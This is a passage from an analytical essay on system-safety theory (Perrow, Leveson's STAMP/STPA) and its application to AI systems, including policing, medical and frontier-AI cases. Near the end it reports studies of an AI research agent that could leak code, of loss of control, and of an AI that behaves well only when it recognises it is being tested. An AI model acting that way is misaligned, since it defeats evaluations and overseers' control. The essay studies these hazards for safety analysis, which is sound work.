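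Leveson and colleagues also question whether Perrow's theory fits the accident record. He classes nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over sixty years, and airliners rarely crashed. Mining is lower on his chart but has historically been very dangerous. They think he is wrong to give a whole industry one position on the chart, because designs within it vary and engineers usually choose how tightly to couple them. Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory partly circular.

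This is a good reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable in whole industries, but it is less convincing on added controls. The remedies that Leveson and colleagues recommend include monitoring and interlocks, which usually add parts, and the misleading indicator lights in the Air Force valve system were a form of monitoring. They also concede that simple and loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Their complaint that Perrow's definitions are vague also applies to Leveson's own figure.

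### What the comparisons found

If STAMP is a better account of accidents, people who use STPA should find hazards that users of older methods miss. In her 2011 book, Leveson says that few formal comparisons existed. Her main example is the American missile defence system. Analysts using STPA found ways it could launch a missile inadvertently that earlier work on the separate elements had not identified. Some of these involved no component failure.

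In 2014 Leveson and several colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended safety assessment process, using an aircraft wheel brake system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015) that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. Both examples show that STPA can add to an existing analysis, but not how much a second team would have added by using the older methods again. In the 2014 comparison, STPA's developers were also judging their own method.

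Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more independent test with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA once each, on a different system every time: a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Before each task the students had two hours of training in the method, and then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software. These are the averages:

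| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant, and so was the extra time that STPA took. Despite the extra time, students found about 10% more of the requirements per minute with STPA than with failure modes analysis. They considered the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

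The result favours STPA, but it rests on only nine reports, three for each method, because the 21 participants worked in groups and each group handed in one joint report per task. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so the researchers probably counted a requirement twice if two methods produced it. If so, the column mostly measures the length of each list. The researchers did not compare the lists with a known set of real dangers, and they took the types of requirement partly from Leveson's book, which may have helped STPA in the second column.

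By contrast, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the two methods gave similar results for a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically. The study compared a new failure modes analysis (FMEA) with an STPA analysis from an earlier study. It was a qualitative study of one system, so it cannot show that the methods are equally good in general. The older method, FMEA, was not confined to broken parts, because the analysts used a version for software that also covers incorrect behaviour, such as unnecessary braking caused by a defect in the program that determines the brake pressure.

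More recent work has not settled the question. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) repeats Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more causes than older methods while taking less time and fewer resources. The Stuttgart students needed more time with STPA, but they were beginners working on small examples, and experienced teams on large projects might do better.

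Even experienced engineers can apply STPA poorly. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were experienced and talented, but the project was not producing the expected results, and the auditors found clear gaps in how the team had carried out the method. It is reasonable to blame the execution, but the same allowance should then be made for fault trees, because some of Leveson's complaints about them, such as the box labelled "Software Fails", are about poor execution.

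None of these comparisons followed systems into service to see whether STPA led to fewer accidents. A clear win for STPA would not prove its theory right either, because a good set of questions about each command might produce longer lists for any system, however simple. If organized complexity is the reason older methods fall short, STPA's advantage should grow as systems become more complex. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner rated the train doors low in complexity, the brakes medium and the collision avoidance system high. Across the three, STPA's share of the requirements had a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points, so it cannot have grown much from the simplest system to the most complex. This is weak evidence, because only one group used STPA on each system, but no other result in these studies comes as close to testing the theory itself.

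## How has the argument been applied to machine learning and AI systems?

Machine learning engineers train a model on examples instead of writing out the rules it follows, and they usually judge it by its average score on held-out examples. Leveson's argument bears on this evaluation because engineers both test the model apart from the rest of the system and summarize the results statistically. Several writers on AI have taken up her work, though most use STAMP or STPA without her claim about organized complexity.

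### Predictive policing

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, turns seven lessons from Leveson's book into advice about AI. Dobbe cites Leveson for the term "organized complexity" and says that AI systems in use typically show it, so neither divide-and-conquer analysis nor statistics is enough on its own.

The chapter offers little support for the statistical half of this claim. Dobbe returns to it by arguing that training a model to make good outputs more probable never guarantees that it will avoid bad ones. That is true, but it doesn't show that averages are unhelpful, since insurers rely on them successfully without guarantees.

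The chapter's example for the other half is a model that police use to predict crime. Its developers can adjust it until its outputs satisfy a statistical measure of fairness. But officers still decide whom to arrest, and if police practice is biased, they will go on making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Developers may then use those arrests to retrain the model or test a new one.

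Suppose that two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime and that a fair model sends half the patrols to each. Officers are a little quicker to arrest people in the first neighbourhood, so a patrol there makes 10% more arrests. In the first year, that neighbourhood has 52% of the arrests (1.1/2.1). If the developers retrain the model every year on the latest arrests, and patrols follow its predictions, the ratio of arrests between the neighbourhoods grows by a factor of 1.1 each year, reaching about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) in the tenth. The first neighbourhood then has 72% of the arrests but still only half the crime. Each year, the model predicts the neighbourhood's share of arrests to within 2.5 percentage points, so anyone who checks it against arrest records will think it accurate.

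Arrest records are partly a result of the model's earlier predictions, and this loop breaks the assumption that the parts of a system operate independently, without feedback. Someone who tests the model alone misses the loop by treating the records as a fixed input. Correcting the model's bias once is not enough, because the bias returns with the next year's records.

But feedback alone does not make policing too complex to analyse. A calculator is enough to work out a century of my two-neighbourhood example, and Weaver would have called that a problem of simplicity. The case for organized complexity has to rest on what the example leaves out, such as residents who stop reporting crimes and officials who move budgets when arrest figures change. Dobbe's remedy, which doesn't depend on that stronger case, is to draw the boundary of the analysis widely enough to include where the data comes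 from and how the police use the tool.

Dobbe thinks it is naive to expect Leveson's methods to carry over easily to AI, because AI's flexibility makes it hard to describe what a system should do and how it might fail. The methods can also reinforce existing power relationships, so Dobbe wants the people at risk to have a say in the analysis.

### A return to Weaver

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, draw directly on Weaver. They describe his three classes, then cite Simon on near decomposability and Perrow and Leveson on accidents. They also say that Weaver counted technological problems as organized complexity, which fits Leveson's extension of the idea better than it fits Weaver's own examples.

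Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and a company called OptiMax AI conclude that a business should not judge AI by its forecasts alone. A decision must also suit the organization's goals, follow its rules about who may decide what, and be physically possible. They propose one model of the organization, another of its physical operations, and a layer that translates between the two. They do not use STAMP or STPA. Their design starts from organized complexity but relies on near decomposability, because they follow Simon in representing only the links between parts that could change a decision.

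The paper illustrates the framework with the Chinese online retailer JD.com, a telecommunications operator and the vehicles that carry material around a chip factory. In a 30-day field experiment at JD.com covering 61,430 orders, a new inventory system cut total inventory costs by 40.4%. The experiment tested one inventory method. According to the paper, nobody has yet validated the complete framework, and the factory results, which come from simulations, should not be treated as gains in real output.

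The JD.com result is itself an average over thousands of products, in a business that the authors call a "hyper-scale complex system". Statistics can evidently still answer some useful questions about such a business, including how much its inventory costs.

### When a test score is informative

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on scores, but their argument does not use the idea of organized complexity. It starts from emergence and from accidents in which every component works as specified. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for models that sort cases into two groups. It equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

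They draw six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and match each lesson with a habit in the AI industry. For example, they compare organizations that suppressed bad news to technology companies that sideline research on the harms of their products. The parallels are plausible, but most of the chosen cases ended badly, so they cannot show how often organizations with the same habits avoid disaster.

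Average scores can be very informative in the right conditions. Suppose a model reads handwritten postcodes and gets 98% of 10,000 test envelopes right. If those envelopes are a random sample of the post at a sorting office that handles a million letters a day, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, and the office can plan for roughly 20,000 misreadings a day. The office is in much the same position as Weaver's insurance company, because the model doesn't change how people write and one misreading has little to do with the next.

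Shared errors can do harm without changing the average error rate. Suppose five employers each use a model that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the models err independently, a good applicant who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by every one. If the employers all use the same model and the same application form, that chance is 1 in 10, even though each employer's error rate is still 10%.

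A score may also measure the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health services used to identify high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias, but they could not have found this problem by testing how well the model predicted costs, because the error was in using cost to measure illness.

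A model that scores well at one hospital may also do worse at another with different patients, or after staff start to rely on it. Shen and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model distinguished poorly between patients with and without sepsis, missed cases, and contributed to alert fatigue among staff.

It took statistics to discover this, though. Fresh measurements of a system in use can often correct an old test score, and in the policing example a survey of crime victims would be a check that does not depend on arrests. Such measurements are much less help with rare disasters, because the necessary tests would take far too long, as Butler and Finelli found for flight software.

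Kroll and colleagues go further and say that a system that causes harm is unsafe at any level of performance. This standard is hard to apply in fields like cancer screening, where every available program will miss some patients and a hospital choosing between two still needs to know which misses fewer.

### Trying STPA on AI systems

Kroll and colleagues consider STAMP promising for AI but are unsure whether it will transfer. They ask whether the method must change for programs that engineers specify through examples, and whether engineering language leaves out too much of what matters about social harms. They also worry that a more detailed analysis makes people more likely to wrongly assume that a system that passes it is safe.

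There is some earlier evidence on these questions. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three quite different systems:

| System | Type of model | Main sources of information | Losses considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements | A meeting with developers and a published paper | 4 |
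| Automatic insulin dosing for diabetes | Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | 4 |
| Making storyboards for videos | Text-to-image generator | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants | 6 |

The lead author drew three control diagrams for each system, nine in all. The researchers found that they could use the steps of STPA but had to adapt them, because a component's role may depend on how people use it. The sepsis alarm, for example, is only advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but it acts as a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. The researchers also added a class of scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a model can do faster than anyone changes the safeguards.

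Only two of the 14 losses concern death or injury. The others include lost time, privacy and creativity, which are much harder to turn into constraints. An engineer can specify a maximum safe dose of insulin, but it is far from clear what limiting the loss of creativity would mean for an image generator.

The researchers identified the hazard of a doctor misdiagnosing a baby after trusting the alarm too much or misunderstanding it. They argue that testing the model alone could show acceptable performance and miss this hazard. The example is convincing, but they did not have a second team analyze the same systems with another method. They acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all of AI, and that describing relationships as control and feedback captures collaboration poorly. None of the cases involved an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision.

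In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and could leak valuable code. Mylius followed one hazard from a list of 18 and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. Their possible causes ranged from software bugs to managers delaying a shutdown because they want to finish urgent research.

Mylius found causes that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not made explicit. But the earlier argument was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius says that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The study is therefore better evidence for working systematically than for STPA in particular. On the effort required, Mylius cites a Google trial in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least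 four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of online services, so it is weak evidence of how much work an AI system would need.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) produced a list of prompts for other analysts. They treat loss of control as a failure to keep a system that contains AI within its safety constraints. They examined a simple control loop in which a human controls such a system, and asked how each part could go wrong. For instance, an organization may depend on the AI so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off, or may relax its rules because no accident has happened yet.

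They tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. This shows the list is usable, but they do not claim it is complete or better than the alternatives. They leave out several important arrangements, including interactions among AI agents and systems in which an AI is the controller.

### The network and the system around it

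Dobbe's claim is about AI systems in use, including the people and institutions around them. Readers can easily confuse it with the separate claim that a neural network is itself an example of organized complexity. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections.

There is a reasonable case for the second claim. A large network can have billions of connections, and because training has arranged them, they are not random. Neither a single connection nor an average over all of them is likely to explain why the network gave a particular answer. But in Weaver's scheme, the classification depends on the question. How often the same network misreads postcodes, for example, is a statistical problem that a sorting office can solve without examining the network's connections.

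How hard a model is to understand doesn't determine how complex the system around it is. The sepsis model that Rismani and colleagues studied is a linear regression, so an engineer can read every weight in it, but the hazard involves doctors, hospital rules and the timing of blood tests. Replacing a complicated sepsis model with a simple one would make its alarms easier to explain, but it wouldn't determine how doctors respond to them. A neural network that nobody understands can also do a routine job in a system with hardly any feedback.

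Kroll and colleagues warn against treating a large model as one component simply because it comes as a single product. In their view, this hides many inputs, parts and human choices. A safety analysis may still be able to treat the model as one component if it only examines what happens when the output is wrong. Engineers need to look inside the model to learn when its output will be wrong or how to fix it.

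### A controller whose process model nobody can read

Analysts use STPA to find out why a controller might act unsafely, and one common reason is a faulty process model. Engineers could trace through the Mars Polar Lander's software to see how it took a false signal to mean that the craft had landed. But a program that has learned to control an insulin pump may contain no single value that stands for the patient's condition.

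Analysts can still do much of STPA. "The controller gives insulin while blood sugar is too low" is an unsafe control action whatever the program contains, and engineers can build a pump that blocks any dose above a maximum. Barrett and colleagues point out that analysts already apply STPA to systems run by people, who are also somewhat inscrutable. The comparison is only partly helpful, because analysts can interview an operator and have long experience of the mistakes that tired or badly informed people make. They have much less information about a new kind of model, and Barrett and colleagues accept that its speed and capacity for deception may be very different from a person's.

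Sometimes the relevant process model belongs to an organization, and anyone can examine it. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the authorities should have included the effects of a false accusation in their process model, which would have led them to require proper ways to challenge a decision. They could have done so without understanding how the software calculated its risk scores.

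An unreadable controller hampers the last step of STPA most. An analyst can suggest that the insulin program might mistake a sensor fault for a rise in blood sugar, but cannot inspect its process model to check. Engineers also cannot correct the mistake by editing a line of code. They have to retrain the program and test it again, so they still depend on test scores. Dobbe noted in 2022 that building safety constraints into training was notoriously hard, and recommended fail-safe mechanisms outside the model.

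Such mechanisms work best when engineers can define the danger as something other equipment can measure. A maximum dose protects a patient from too much insulin but not from too little. Nobody can list in advance every harmful picture a text-to-image generator could produce. Rismani and colleagues therefore limited part of that analysis to making and publishing a particular storyboard, where the artist chooses the prompts and decides what to release.

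People in charge of an AI system also need a process model of the AI itself. Barrett and colleagues list six ways they can get this model wrong, such as overestimating what the AI can do or failing to notice that its surroundings have changed. In the most troubling case, the AI recognizes when it is being tested and behaves well only then. More tests of the same kind would make its operators more confident but no safer. STPA can prompt engineers to consider this possibility, but they would have to study a particular AI to find out whether it behaves this way. Barrett and colleagues think such work, including attempts to interpret an AI's inner workings, belongs mainly in development, before the system goes into operation.
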